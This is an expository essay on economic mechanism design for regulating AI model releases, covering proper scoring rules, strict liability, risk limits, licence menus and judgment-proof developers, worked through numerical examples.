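When payments depend only on reports, a developer chooses from a menu with one price for each outcome. When payments also depend on whether harm occurs, the menu can offer several contracts for the same outcome, each stating what the developer pays if harm occurs and what it pays if it doesn't. Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022), in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, point out that a proper scoring rule is such a menu, because choosing a contract reveals what the chooser believes. A contract with a large penalty for harm looks cheaper to a developer that thinks harm is unlikely than to one that thinks it is likely, so two developers with the same valuation can make different choices.

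Frongillo and Kash, in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012, later revised), prove a single theorem that covers both scoring rules and mechanisms. Let *U*(*t*′, *t*) be the expected payoff of a participant that has type *t* and reports *t*′. Their theorem applies when a graph of this payoff against the true type is a straight line (or, for types made up of several numbers, a flat surface) for each fixed report. Honesty is then optimal exactly when there is a convex function *G* such that

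*U*(*t*′, *t*) = *G*(*t*′) + *d*(*t* − *t*′),

where *d* is the slope of *G* at *t*′. Here *G*(*t*) is what type *t* gets by reporting honestly. For a forecaster, the type is a probability, and this is the same formula as the one for the expected score. In a mechanism with report-only payments, the type is a list of values for the outcomes, and the slope identifies the outcome that the participant receives. A developer that gets full release gains one dollar for each extra dollar that full release is worth to it, and gains nothing if some other outcome becomes more valuable.

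In the daily-deals model, the type contains both values and probabilities, so *G* has a slope with respect to each. The slope with respect to the values again identifies the outcome. The slope with respect to the probability of harm is the difference between what the developer receives if harm occurs and what it receives if not. Payments that depend only on the report make this difference zero, which also shows why they can't elicit a risk that doesn't affect the developer's own valuation.

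Frongillo and Kash use their theorem to rederive Cai and colleagues' result. For a given outcome, each contract's expected payment is a straight line plotted against the probability of harm, and a developer picks the contract whose line is highest at its own probability. The maximum of a set of straight lines is always convex, which is also why *g* must be convex. Frongillo and Kash's theorem covers one participant at a time, holding the others' reports fixed. Roberts' theorem adds a restriction on how several participants' choices can be combined.

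### Strict liability as a scoring rule

Suppose a disaster would cost the public *L*, the regulator weights harm by λ, and a release has a probability *p* of causing the disaster. The weighted expected harm is λ*Lp*, so *g*(*p*) = −λ*Lp*. The graph of *g* is a straight line with a slope of −λ*L*, and the formulas give

*S*(*r*, 1) = −λ*Lr* − (1 − *r*)λ*L* = −λ*L* and *S*(*r*, 0) = −λ*Lr* + *r*λ*L* = 0.

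The developer pays λ*L* if the disaster happens and nothing if it doesn't. When λ is 1, this is *strict liability*, under which whoever causes harm has to pay for it, however careful they were. For other values of λ, the developer pays the strict liability amount multiplied by the weight λ, so a regulator that counts each dollar of public loss as two dollars has to charge twice the damage.

In the running example, *L* is 50,000. With λ at 1, the developer of the riskier model chooses restricted release and the developer of the safer model chooses full release, as on the liability track that Fryer proposes. Their average profits equal the regulator's own scores, and the same is true for any other weight:

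| Weight λ | Payment after a disaster | Safer model: choice (average profit) | Riskier model: choice (average profit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25,000 | Full release (300) | Full release (150) |
| 1 | 50,000 | Full release (200) | Restricted release (100) |
| 2 | 100,000 | Restricted release (110) | Restricted release (50) |
| 4 | 200,000 | Restricted release (70) | No release (0) |

Strict liability also corrects the two mistakes that no price difference could fix when the developer itself would lose 10,000 in a disaster. The developer of the riskier model now weighs its extra 300 from full release against the whole extra expected loss of 540 and chooses restricted release. The developer of the safer model weighs its extra 220 against an extra expected loss of 216 and chooses full release. The regulator doesn't need to know either company's profits.

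Some proposals for governing AI already contain similar charges. *Resourced Authority* (2026) models a company that posts a bond when it deploys an AI agent and forfeits the bond if harm is verified, so the company bears the expected harm itself. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) makes a case for strict-liability offences for developers whose agents endanger society, comparing them to companies that let chemicals into waterways. But a criminal fine would lead developers to make the regulator's preferred choice only if the fine matched the weighted harm, and all these charges work only if the company can pay them.

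### Getting the developer to state the risk exactly

Under strict liability, a developer has no reason to lie about the probability of disaster but little reason to be exact, because its payment depends only on the decision and on what happens. Suppose the risk under restricted release is always a tenth of the risk under full release, and the developer reports its valuation honestly. The regulator then allows full release for any reported risk up to about 0.55%. The developer of the safer model, whose true risk is 0.4%, could report 0.1% or 0.5% without changing the decision or its payment. The scoring rule is therefore proper but not strictly proper, meaning that the true probability is a best report but not the only one.

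This doesn't matter if the regulator only wants the right release decision. It does matter if the regulator also wants to use the number to plan emergency services, for instance, or to warn companies that build on the model. For that purpose it needs a strictly convex *g*, such as

*g*(*p*) = −*Ap*(2 − *p*),

where *A* is a sum of money. The slope is −2*A*(1 − *p*), and the formulas give a payment by the developer of *Ar*² if nothing happens and *A*(1 + (1 − *r*)²) if the disaster happens. This amounts to a liability of *A* for a disaster, plus a Brier penalty of *A* times the squared error of the forecast. If the true probability is *p*, the average payment is *Ap*(2 − *p*) + *A*(*r* − *p*)². The second term disappears only if the report is honest, so honesty is strictly best.

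For small probabilities, *Ap*(2 − *p*) is close to 2*Ap*. Setting *A* at 25,000 therefore gives nearly the same average charges as strict liability for a loss of 50,000:

| Reported risk | Pays if no disaster | Pays after a disaster | Difference | Average payment if honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.4 | 49,800 | 49,800 | 199.6 |
| 1% | 2.5 | 49,502 | 49,500 | 497.5 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 41,000 | 40,000 | 9,000 |

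The release decisions in the running example stay the same, but a developer gains little from reporting precisely. If it got full release and understated a 1% risk as 0.4%, it would lose only $900,000 on average, under a scheme in which a disaster costs it nearly $50 billion. The logarithmic score, another standard rule, is much more sensitive to errors about small probabilities. With the same multiplier, the same understatement would cost nearly ninety times as much. But the penalty has no upper limit, so a developer that reported zero risk would owe an infinite amount after a disaster.

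Even a strictly proper rule scores only the forecast for the outcome the regulator chooses. If the regulator allows full release, it never observes what would have happened under restricted release. A developer could therefore misstate the risk of restricted release without penalty, as long as the misstatement didn't change the decision.

These calculations assume that a company cares only about its average profit. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that a rule that is proper for such a forecaster may not be proper for a risk-averse one. With the quadratic rule, a developer that reports a higher risk pays more in the likely case that nothing happens and less after a disaster. A cautious company would therefore overstate the risk as insurance. Under strict liability, it can't insure itself through its report, but a company that fears ruin might choose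 restricted release even for the safer model.

### The incentive to prevent harm

Subtracting the two formulas for the scoring rule gives

*S*(*r*, 1) − *S*(*r*, 0) = *g*′(*r*).

So the slope of *g* is how much a disaster changes the developer's payment. The slope is negative when *g* falls as risk rises, and its size determines how much the developer will spend on safety after reporting. Reducing the probability of disaster by one percentage point saves the developer, on average, 1% of the change in payment.

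Strict liability makes the difference λ*L* for every developer, so each gains exactly as much from a safety measure as the regulator thinks the measure is worth. Suppose a fix would lower the riskier model's chance of disaster under full release from 1% to 0.4%. If the fix costs 80, the developer would fix the model and release it fully, because that makes 400 − 80 − 200 = 120, compared with 100 from restricted release without the fix. If the fix costs 120, full release would make only 80, so the developer would choose restricted release. The regulator would make the same choices. If payments depended only on reports, the developer wouldn't spend anything on the fix unless a disaster would also hurt its own business.

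A strictly convex *g* makes the difference smaller for developers that report higher risks, because its slope becomes less negative as the reported risk rises. Under the quadratic rule, the difference falls from 49,800 at a reported risk of 0.4% to 40,000 at 20%. Suppose a developer reports 20%, gets permission, and then unexpectedly finds a way to remove the risk entirely. The regulator values this at 9,000, but the developer saves only 8,000 on average. Developers with the most dangerous models therefore have the weakest incentive to make them safer after reporting. The effect is negligible for the small probabilities in the running example, but it can't be avoided altogether, because a rule that makes exact honesty strictly best must offer different contracts to developers with different risks.

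A bad choice of *g* can reward a developer for causing harm. Suppose the regulator uses only the Brier penalty, without the liability of *A*. A developer that reported a 90% chance of disaster then pays 0.01*A* if the disaster happens and 0.81*A* if it doesn't, so it is better off if the disaster happens. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warn that a prediction market on whether a terrorist attack will happen could encourage terrorism in the same way, and they characterise the proper scoring rules that don't encourage undesirable actions. In the quadratic rule, the liability of *A* removes this danger because the slope −2*A*(1 − *p*) is never positive.

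The general mechanism can also take precautions into account before the decision. Cai and colleagues describe a principal who hires agents and can see whether each one succeeds but not how hard they work. The principal treats every assignment of effort as a separate outcome, and agents report the cost and the chance of success at each level of effort. An AI regulator could treat "full release with six more months of testing" as a separate outcome and ask what the testing would cost and how much risk would remain. A developer that skipped the testing would still face the contract for the lower risk. It could expect to do no better than if it had honestly reported the risk without testing and been allowed to release. The regulator would have chosen release without testing if that had been better overall, so the developer gains nothing by skipping the tests.

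## Choose a way of weighing harm that can be implemented

The mechanism described by Cai and colleagues works only if the function *g*, which measures the third party's welfare, is convex in each developer's reported probabilities. The regulator subtracts a *deduction* for harm, *D*(*p*) = −*g*(*p*), from the developers' total value. When *g* is convex, *D* is either a straight line or *concave*, so each extra percentage point of risk adds no more to the deduction than the point before it. A cautious regulator might want to treat the step from 1% to 2% as worse than the step from 0% to 1%, but no payments can make the mechanism truthful with that weighting.

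### Why the deduction can't accelerate

Suppose the regulator is deciding whether developer A may release its model, and the other developers' reports are fixed. As in the menu of contracts described earlier, each contract's average cost is a straight line when plotted against the probability of disaster, *p*. Let *m*(*p*) be the average cost of the cheapest contract that includes permission. The graph of *m* follows the lowest of the lines for these contracts at each *p*, so *m* is concave whatever contracts the regulator offers.

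Suppose that A pays nothing if the regulator refuses. A then wants permission if its value *v* is above *m*(*p*), and doesn't want it if *v* is below. The regulator wants to give permission if *v* − *D*(*p*) is greater than *K*, the best score it could reach without A's release. *K* depends only on the other developers' reports. The regulator's cutoff for *v* is therefore *D*(*p*) + *K*, while A's is *m*(*p*). In a truthful mechanism the two cutoffs must agree at every level of risk, so

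*D*(*p*) = *m*(*p*) − *K*.

The deduction is a concave function minus a constant, so it is also concave. Frongillo and Kash use the same step to rederive the result. The points where a developer is indifferent between two outcomes are fixed, and they determine the function up to a constant.

Suppose, for example, that the regulator deducts 10,000*p² (in millions of dollars, as before), which is 100 at a risk of 10%, 400 at 20% and 900 at 30%. With only one developer, it wants to allow release whenever the value is above the deduction. To keep out developers with a value below 100 at a risk of 10%, every contract must cost at least 100 on average at that risk. Likewise, every contract must cost at least 900 on average at a risk of 30%. A contract's average cost at 20% is halfway between its average costs at 10% and 30%, so it is at least 500. A developer with a risk of 20% and a value of 450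 will therefore turn down every contract, even though the regulator wants it to release its model.

For risks between 0% and 30%, the straight line 3,000*p* − 112.5 is the closest the regulator can get to this deduction. The regulator would charge 3,000 after a disaster and pay a subsidy of 112.5 for every release. The line is never more than 112.5 from the intended deduction, so it gives the wrong decision only for developers whose value is within 112.5 of the intended cutoff.

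The running example doesn't show any of this because it has only two kinds of model, with risks of 0.4% and 1%. Any two points lie on a straight line, so the regulator could choose any deductions for those two risks. The restriction starts to matter when a third level of risk is possible.

Cai and colleagues extend the proof to any number of developers and outcomes. They calculate the value at which the mechanism switches to each outcome in two ways, from the developer's choice of contract and from the regulator's objective, and set the results equal. On the developer's side, only the term from the cheapest contract depends on its risk under that outcome. So *D* must be concave in each developer's own probabilities when the others' are held fixed. The proof varies the risk of one outcome without changing the risks of the others, whereas restricted release in the running example always carries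 a tenth of the risk of full release. The concavity requirement still applies despite this link, because the regulator can compare either kind of release with no release, which carries no risk.

Frongillo and Kash also show that the private fact doesn't have to be a probability. If a regulator asks how many incidents to expect in a year and charges for each one, its deduction can't grow at an increasing rate as the expected number rises either.

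### Which weightings pass

For a single possible disaster that would cost the public *L*, some common ways of weighing harm compare as follows:

| Deduction for a release | Formula | Can it be implemented? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm, at any weight | λ*Lp* | Yes |
| Expected harm plus a fixed amount for any release | *F* + λ*Lp* | Yes |
| Average harm in the worst 5% of cases | 20*Lp*, up to a maximum of *L* | Yes |
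| Expected harm plus a multiple of its variance | *Lp* + δ*L*²*p*(1 − *p*) | Yes |
| Square root of the probability | *k*√*p* | Yes, but with unlimited penalties |
| Square of the probability | *kp*² | No |
| Harm at the 99th percentile | 0 if *p* is at most 1%, otherwise *L* | No |
| Ban above a risk limit | 0 up to the limit, prohibitive above it | No |

The third, fourth and seventh rows come from finance, where banks and insurers use such measures to decide how much capital to hold. Acciaio and Svindland (2013) show in *Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?* that the average loss in the worst cases is concave with respect to mixing probability distributions. So are the mean-variance measure and the entropic measure, which gives exponentially more weight to larger losses. They also construct measures that satisfy the usual requirements for a sensible measure of financial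 risk but are not concave.

The 99th-percentile measure, known as *value at risk*, fails here because it jumps from no harm at a 0.9% chance of disaster to the full loss at 1.1%. A regulator used to value at risk could switch to the average of the worst cases. For disasters as rare as those in the running example, that amounts to strict liability with a weight of 20.

The square-root deduction suits a regulator that cares most about whether there is any risk at all. With *k* at 2,000, the deduction is 20 for a risk of 0.01% and 200 for 1%, so a hundredfold rise in risk only multiplies the deduction by ten. Under the scoring-rule formulas from the previous section, a developer that reports 1% pays about 10,000 after a disaster, and one that reports 0.01% pays about 100,000. The penalty grows without limit as the reported risk approaches zero.

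A regulator with several developers has slightly more freedom, because the condition applies to each developer separately. Suppose two developers' models run an electricity grid, and each can take over if the other fails. A blackout would cause harm of 100,000, but it happens only if both models fail, and their failures are independent. The expected harm is 100,000 times the product of the two probabilities. It is 10 if each model has a 1% chance of failing and 40 if each has a 2% chance, so doubling both risks quadruples the harm. The deduction is still implementable, because it is linear in each model's probability when the other's is fixed. The regulator can take account of dangerous combinations as long as the deduction doesn't rise at an increasing rate with any one developer's own risk.

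### What "risk-averse" means here

Cai and colleagues call a convex *g* risk-averse, a term that sounds reassuring to a cautious regulator. In their example, each of 100 consumers gains *p*² from seeing a coupon that they will buy with probability *p*. If 50 consumers see a coupon they are certain to buy and the other 50 see one they will never buy, the total gain is 50. If all 100 see a coupon they will buy with a probability of 50%, the total gain is 25. The platform therefore prefers the sure purchases, even though the expected number of purchases is 50 in both cases.

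The same preference can apply to harm from 100 models that will cause 50 accidents on average. In one case, 50 of the models are certain to cause an accident and the other 50 are certain to be safe. In the other case, each model has a 50% chance of causing an accident. A regulator with a concave deduction subtracts at least as much in the second case as in the first. Acciaio and Svindland give a reason why a measure of risk should behave this way. Mixing two distributions is like tossing a coin to decide which one applies, and the toss adds risk.

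So the regulator is averse to uncertainty about whether harm will occur. This aversion doesn't make it more cautious as the probability rises, and can conflict with ordinary ideas of precaution. Many people would rather allow two models with a 1% risk each than one with no risk and one with a 2% risk, since the second pair exposes somebody to a more dangerous product. A deduction based on the square of the probability would favor the same pair, but no implementable deduction can, because it must be concave, and a concave function always subtracts at least as much for the two equal risks as for the unequal pair.

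Economists usually associate risk aversion with a *concave* function, and Cai and colleagues warn readers not to confuse that function with *g*. The usual function converts amounts of money into welfare, while *g* converts probabilities into welfare. The regulator can still be risk-averse in the usual sense by counting severe disasters at more than their cost. Suppose a release has a 2% chance of an incident costing 1,000 and a 0.4% chance of a disaster costing 50,000. The expected harm is 20 + 200 = 220. If the regulator counts the disaster at three times its cost, the deduction rises to 20 + 600 = 620, and the developer pays 1,000 after the incident or 150,000 after the disaster. The regulator can choose any weight for each size of disaster, because the weighted average is still linear in the probabilities.

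A regulator that wants to be precautionary should therefore put its caution into how it counts the damage and leave the probabilities alone.

### A limit on risk

Laws often set limits instead of weighing harm against benefit. For example, a regulator might want the most valuable release that keeps the chance of disaster below 0.5%. Cai and colleagues explain why no mechanism can enforce such a limit exactly. The regulator sees only whether the disaster happens, and that single outcome can't distinguish between two nearly equal risks. With a penalty of 50,000 for a disaster, developers with risks of 0.49% and 0.51% face average penalties that differ by only 10.

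The regulator could still try to enforce the limit by making the penalty large. Suppose a release can be worth up to 1,000 to its developer. To deter even the most valuable release at a risk of 0.5%, the penalty must be 200,000, four times the damage. Developers below the limit face the same penalty:

| Risk | Average penalty | Developers that still release |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | All |
| 0.1% | 200 | Those with a value above 200 |
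| 0.25% | 500 | Those with a value above 500 |
| 0.4% | 800 | Those with a value above 800 |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | None |

The safer model in the running example has a risk of 0.4%, which is within the limit, but full release is worth only 400 to its developer. The penalty that keeps out the most valuable dangerous models also keeps out this one.

A subsidy for harmless releases would bring such developers back. If the regulator paid 4,000 for each release that caused no disaster and charged 996,000 for each one that did, the average cost to a developer would be zero at a risk of 0.4% and 1,000 at a risk of 0.5%. Every developer with a risk below 0.4% would release its model, and none with a risk above 0.5% would. The limit would be imprecise only between those two risks. But the regulator would have to pay $4 billion for each harmless release and charge almost $1 trillion after a disaster. The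 subsidy would also give developers a reason to release worthless models, provided they were safe enough.

Worthless models are a bigger problem when developers compete for a single licence. Cai and colleagues find that a scheme of this kind can choose a perfectly safe bidder with no value over a valuable one with a very small risk. They then prove that no deterministic truthful mechanism avoids this problem.

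Suppose a government will choose one model to run a public service. It wants the winner's risk to be below 0.5%. It also wants the winner to be worth at least a tenth as much as the best model with a risk of 0.1% or less. Developer A has one rival, B, whose model is worth 10 and has a risk of 0.1%. The government's aims restrict what A's contracts can cost, compared with what A pays if it loses:

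- If A's model is worth less than 1, A must lose even if the model has no risk. Every contract must therefore cost at least 1 at zero risk.
- If the risk of A's model is above 0.5%, A must lose even if the model is worth 1,000. Every contract must therefore cost at least 1,000 at a risk of 0.5%.
- A risk of 0.1% is a fifth of the way from zero to the limit. Every contract must therefore cost at least four-fifths of 1 plus a fifth of 1,000, or 200.8, at that risk.

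But if A's model has a risk of 0.1% and is worth 150, A has to win, because B's model is worth less than a tenth as much. A will not pay 200.8 for something worth 150, so the government can't achieve both aims.

The same contradiction appears even if the government settles for a hundredth or a thousandth of the best value, as long as B's model is worth little enough. In general, when the limit is *R* and the highest possible value is *V*, a developer with risk *r* can be sure of winning only if its value is at least about *V* × *r*/*R*, which is zero only when *r* is zero. The government can therefore guarantee a fixed share of the best value only if it measures "best" among models with no risk.

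Knowing that no model falls near the limit doesn't make it work either. Frongillo and Kash show that any scoring rule that is truthful for some set of forecasts can be extended to one that is truthful for every mixture of them. Suppose all risks are either at most 0.4% or at least 1%, and the regulator wants to deduct nothing in the first group and 1,000 in the second. Any contract that deducts at least 0 at zero risk and at least 1,000 at 1% must deduct at least 400 at 0.4%.

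### Requirements that a licence can enforce

Singh and colleagues reach a more encouraging conclusion about limits. In their model, an AI provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence from a menu. Each licence states how much revenue the provider may earn, depending on the evidence the regulator later observes about its model. The regulator wants no licence to be profitable for a provider that breaks its requirement, and at least one to be profitable for each provider that meets it.

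Such a menu can enforce a risk limit. Suppose the fee is 398, and the licence allows revenue of 400 if no disaster happens and nothing if one does. A provider with a 0.4% risk expects revenue of 398.4 and enters, while one with a 1% risk expects 396 and stays out. The limit is 0.5%, where expected revenue equals the fee.

Singh and colleagues prove that a menu of this kind exists if and only if the set of non-compliant models is closed and convex. *Closed* means that a model exactly on the limit counts as non-compliant. *Convex* means that a provider can't turn non-compliant models into a compliant one by mixing them, for example by choosing at random which model answers each request. Convexity is necessary because a licence's expected revenue from a mixture is the average of its expected revenues from the parts, so if no licence is profitable for either of two models, none is profitable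 for a mixture of them. Together, the two conditions are sufficient because a flat surface can separate a closed convex set from any point outside it, and each such surface corresponds to a licence that is profitable for the model outside and unprofitable for every model inside.

A limit on any single average, such as the share of test prompts that produce a dangerous answer, meets this condition, but a checklist usually doesn't. Suppose a regulator passes a model only if it gives dangerous help with cyberattacks on fewer than 1% of test prompts and with biological weapons on fewer than 1%. One model has rates of 1.8% and 0%, and another has 0% and 1.8%, so each fails one criterion. A provider that picks one of the two models at random for each prompt has rates of 0.9% and 0.9% and passes both criteria, although it gives dangerous answers just as often as either model alone.

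The regulator can close this gap by treating every mixture of non-compliant models as non-compliant. In the example, this replaces the two criteria with a single one, that the two rates must add up to less than 1%. Some models that met the original criteria would then fail, such as one with a rate of 0.6% for each kind of danger. A requirement that a model can pass by meeting either of two conditions does not need this change if each condition can be enforced on its own. The non-compliant models are then those that fail both conditions, and the overlap of two convex sets is convex.

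Singh and colleagues contradict themselves about rules that require good performance for every subgroup of users. Their main text includes worst-case performance across subgroups among the measures that work, but their closing discussion lists worst-case subgroup accuracy as one that providers can exploit. The closing discussion is right if the rule sets a minimum accuracy for every subgroup, because such a rule is a checklist with one item per subgroup.

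Their experiments illustrate both halves of the theorem. In a simulation with three prohibited patterns of evidence, a provider that mixed all three equally got a profitable licence from a regulator that tested for each pattern separately, but not from one that tested for all mixtures. In another experiment, programs for recognising birds were not allowed to rely on the background of the photograph. The compliant program's licence rose to the maximum value of 250, while the licence of a program that often relied on the background never covered the entry fee of 15. The researchers chose the fee, the maximum and the prohibited behaviour, so the experiments show that the method can work but not how a real regulator would make those choices.

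A licence can enforce a limit in Singh and colleagues' model, although Cai and colleagues prove that limits fail in theirs. The following explanation is an inference from the two models' assumptions, not a result from either paper. Singh and colleagues' providers gain nothing from entering the market except the revenue that the licence allows. Two providers with the same evidence therefore make the same decision, and the regulator has to find the right cutoff for only one valuation. Cai and colleagues' participants also have a private value for being chosen, so the mechanism needs the right cutoff for all possible values at once.

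In the example with the fee of 398, small differences in what entry is worth to a provider change who enters. The provider with a 1% risk stays out because it would lose 2 on average. If entering the market were worth an extra 3 to it, perhaps because the data it collected would improve its next model, it would enter. The provider with a 0.4% risk expects a profit of only 0.4, so a private cost of 1 would keep it out. With a single known value, the deduction only has to make the refused models form a closed convex set. Both the squared deduction and the jump at a limit can do that, since each refuses every model at or above some level of risk. The deduction has to be concave only when the decision must be right for every possible value.

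A risk limit is therefore most promising where the regulator controls nearly everything the developer stands to gain. A government that buys an AI system for its own use comes close, because it sets the contractor's revenue. When a developer sells a model to the public, the regulator can't observe the developer's business value, so a weight on expected harm is safer.

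## Set penalties high enough and make harm observable

Strict liability leads developers to the regulator's preferred choice only if they can pay for the harm and the regulator can tell who caused it. In the running example, the payment is $50 billion, which few companies could afford. Investigators might also take years to discover some harms from AI, or never trace them to a particular model.

### How large the penalty must be

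For the riskier model, full release is worth $250 million more to the developer than restricted release, but it raises the chance of a disaster from 0.1% to 1%. If the developer has to pay *P* after a disaster, the extra risk costs it 0.009*P* on average. It prefers restricted release only if this is more than $250 million, so *P* must be above $250 million ÷ 0.009, or about $27.8 billion.

Now suppose the regulator can collect at most $10 billion. Full release leaves the developer with 400 − 100 = 300 on average, and restricted release leaves it with 150 − 10 = 140. The developer chooses full release, as it would without any penalty. A legal cap on fines at that level would have the same effect, however rich the company is.

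A penalty of $27.8 billion, well below the damage, is enough only because the regulator in the example knows what full release is worth. The regulator wants restricted release for the riskier model whenever the extra value of full release is below 450. A developer with an extra value of 440 would choose restricted release only if the penalty were above $48.9 billion. If the regulator doesn't know the value, it has to charge the full $50 billion.

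The penalty's effect also depends on how likely the developer thinks a disaster is. If the developer sincerely thinks that the riskier model's chances of disaster are 0.2% and 0.02%, the penalty has to exceed $139 billion to change its choice. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects developers to underestimate the risk. Founders of technology start-ups tend to be overconfident, and the company that builds the most powerful systems fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger.

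### Companies that can't pay

Lawyers and economists call a company *judgment-proof* if it can't pay in full for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and spend too little on running it safely.

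The earlier example shows the second effect. A fix costs $80 million and lowers the riskier model's chance of disaster from 1% to 0.4%. Under full strict liability, the fix saves the developer $300 million on average, so the developer pays for it. If the developer can lose only $10 billion, the average saving falls to $60 million and the developer doesn't buy the fix.

Shavell shows that a negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it failed to take proper care, works better under such a limit. If a court would regard the fix as proper care, the developer can spend 80 on it and escape all liability, which saves it 100 on average even with the $10 billion limit. But the court has to know what proper care is, and a company that has taken it no longer pays for the harm that remains. The developer would release the fixed model whether the remaining expected loss was 200 or 2,000, and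 it would have no reason to report which.

A limit can also make reports worthless. The quadratic rule described earlier, with *A* at 25,000, charges between $25 billion and $50 billion after a disaster, depending on the reported risk. A developer that can pay only $10 billion would lose all of it after a disaster whatever it had reported, and would pay least without a disaster if it had reported zero risk, so every such developer would report zero.

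The regulator could in principle restore the incentive by paying developers when nothing goes wrong, because the incentive depends on the gap between a developer's payments with and without a disaster. With a $10 billion limit, the regulator would have to pay about $17.8 billion each time no disaster happened, even to a developer that released nothing. Withholding the developer's own earnings until the danger had passed would hardly help, because full release is worth only $0.4 billion to it.

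### A disaster that nobody survives

No court could collect damages after human extinction. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls risks on this scale an extreme judgment-proof problem. Contingent payments also lose their main advantage for these risks, because the only payments anyone would make are those for the case in which nothing happens. Those payments depend only on the report and the decision, so they work like report-only payments. Developers with the same valuation will choose the same contract, except to the extent that they care about their own survival.

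The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed charging developers for the risk of a catastrophe by adding punitive damages when smaller, related accidents happen. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost 1,000,000, and a 5% chance of a lesser accident that tends to have the same cause. The expected loss from the catastrophe is 1,000. If a court added punitive damages of 20,000 for the lesser accident, the developer would pay 1,000 in punitive damages on average, which matches that expected loss.

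Trout objects that this use of punitive damages may be unconstitutional, that suitable accidents may be hard to find, and that courts would estimate the correlation haphazardly. Developers might find it less risky to invest in good lawyers than in safety. Many developers couldn't pay the $20 billion in damages in the example either.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Even strictly proper scoring rules give only a weak incentive to forecast rare events accurately. Suppose a developer's true risk is 1% and it considers reporting 0.1%. The table compares the quadratic rule, with *A* at $1 billion, and a logarithmic rule on the same scale. Under the logarithmic rule, a developer that reports risk *r* pays $1 billion times −ln *r* after a disaster and $1 billion times −ln(1 − *r*) otherwise.

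| Payments in millions of dollars | Quadratic, reports 1% | Quadratic, reports 0.1% | Logarithmic, reports 1% | Logarithmic, reports 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a disaster | 1,980 | 1,998 | 4,605 | 6,908 |
| If no disaster happens | 0.1 | 0.001 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| Average at a true risk of 1% | 19.900 | 19.981 | 56.0 | 70.1 |

Under the quadratic rule, the false report costs the developer $81,000 on average. After a disaster the developer would pay nearly $2 billion, but an honest developer would pay almost as much. The rule measures error in percentage points, so reporting 0.1% instead of 1% carries the same average penalty as reporting 50% instead of 50.9%.

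Under the logarithmic rule, which is sensitive to the ratio between the two figures, the same false report costs about $14 million on average, and the payment after a disaster is $6.9 billion.

Neither amount would deter a developer with much to gain. If the false report were worth 250 to the developer, even the logarithmic rule would need a scale of $17.8 billion to cancel the gain, and the developer would owe $123 billion after a disaster. Liability for the harm has to guide the release decision, and scoring can only make the reported risk more accurate once the developer has little reason left to misstate it.

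Limited liability distorts the logarithmic rule too. If the company in the table can pay at most $5 billion, it owes that amount after a disaster whenever it reported a risk below 0.67%. Of those reports, zero costs the least if no disaster happens. The company then does best to report zero if its true risk is below about 1.8%.

### Harm that is late, hidden or hard to trace

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish companies that can't pay from companies that don't get caught, two problems that earlier writers had treated as one. A regulator can make up for a low chance of catching the developer responsible by raising the penalty. The $27.8 billion penalty has to double to $55.6 billion if investigators would trace half of all disasters to the developer, and rise to $278 billion if they would trace one in ten. The two problems therefore make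 each other worse, because the less often investigators succeed, the sooner the penalty reaches the limit of what a company can pay.

Delay has a similar effect. A company that discounts future costs at 10% a year would need to face a penalty of about $72 billion if it paid ten years after the release. Adding interest to the penalty solves this in theory, but the company may no longer exist by then.

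Poor tracing also lowers the risk that developers report. A scoring rule elicits the probability of the event that triggers the payment, which here is a traced disaster. If investigators trace only one disaster in ten, a developer with a 1% risk does best to report 0.1%, and the regulator has to know the tracing rate to recover the true figure.

With AI, tracing is difficult partly because other businesses build on the developer's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a market in which only those businesses bear the cost of accidents, since the developer doesn't control how they deploy its model. The developer still has some reason to invest in safety, because it can charge more for a safer model, but it may invest too little because its customers keep part of the benefit. The analysis covers ordinary errors and leaves out catastrophes. Members of the public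 harmed by a model they never bought pay the developer no fee, so even this partial incentive disappears for harm to them.

Some harms have no single culprit. Trout's 2025 article mentions the decline of local newspapers, to which advertising markets and social media algorithms both contributed. No court could determine how much each contributed, so penalties for observed harm do not cover such losses.

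Heavy penalties give companies a reason to hide what happened. For a developer facing a $27.8 billion penalty, cutting the chance of being traced from 80% to 60% would be worth $5.6 billion. Rivals may help keep information hidden. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging information about both began to emerge. According to Trout, other nuclear companies pressed them to settle out of court.

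A lower penalty for developers that report their own disasters can counter this. Suppose the authorities would discover 60% of the disasters that developers tried to hide. A developer will then report a disaster if the penalty for reporting it is less than 60% of the penalty for being caught hiding it. To keep the penalty for a reported disaster at $27.8 billion, the regulator must charge at least $46.3 billion for a hidden one that is discovered. But if the developer can pay only $30 billion, the penalty for a reported disaster can't be more than $18 billion, which is too low to prevent full release of the riskier model.

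### Scoring nearer events

Many of these difficulties are smaller if the payment depends on something that happens sooner and more often than a disaster. Suppose an independent evaluator spends a month trying to break a model's safeguards and succeeds with 70% of riskier models and 40% of safer ones. If the developer of a riskier model forecasts a 40% chance that the evaluator will succeed, the quadratic rule on a $1 billion scale costs it $90 million on average, over a thousand times as much as the false report of a 0.1% risk.

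Charging for minor incidents can even reproduce strict liability. Suppose every model causes an average of 2,000 minor incidents per disaster. Over its lifetime, the riskier model then causes 20 incidents on average under full release and 2 under restricted release, while the safer model causes 8 and 0.8. If the regulator charges $25 million per incident, the average charges are $500 million and $50 million for the riskier model and $200 million and $20 million for the safer one. These charges equal the expected harms in the running example, and no developer ever faces a $50 billion bill.

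This depends on the ratio of incidents to disasters being the same for every model. A third model could cause as few incidents as the safer one but have a 1% chance of disaster, perhaps because it behaves well in routine use and fails badly in rare conditions. Its developer would face the same average charges as the developer of the safer model, so it would choose full release. The regulator again could not detect the developer's private information about the chance of disaster, because that information affects neither the developer's valuation nor the incidents that trigger the charges.

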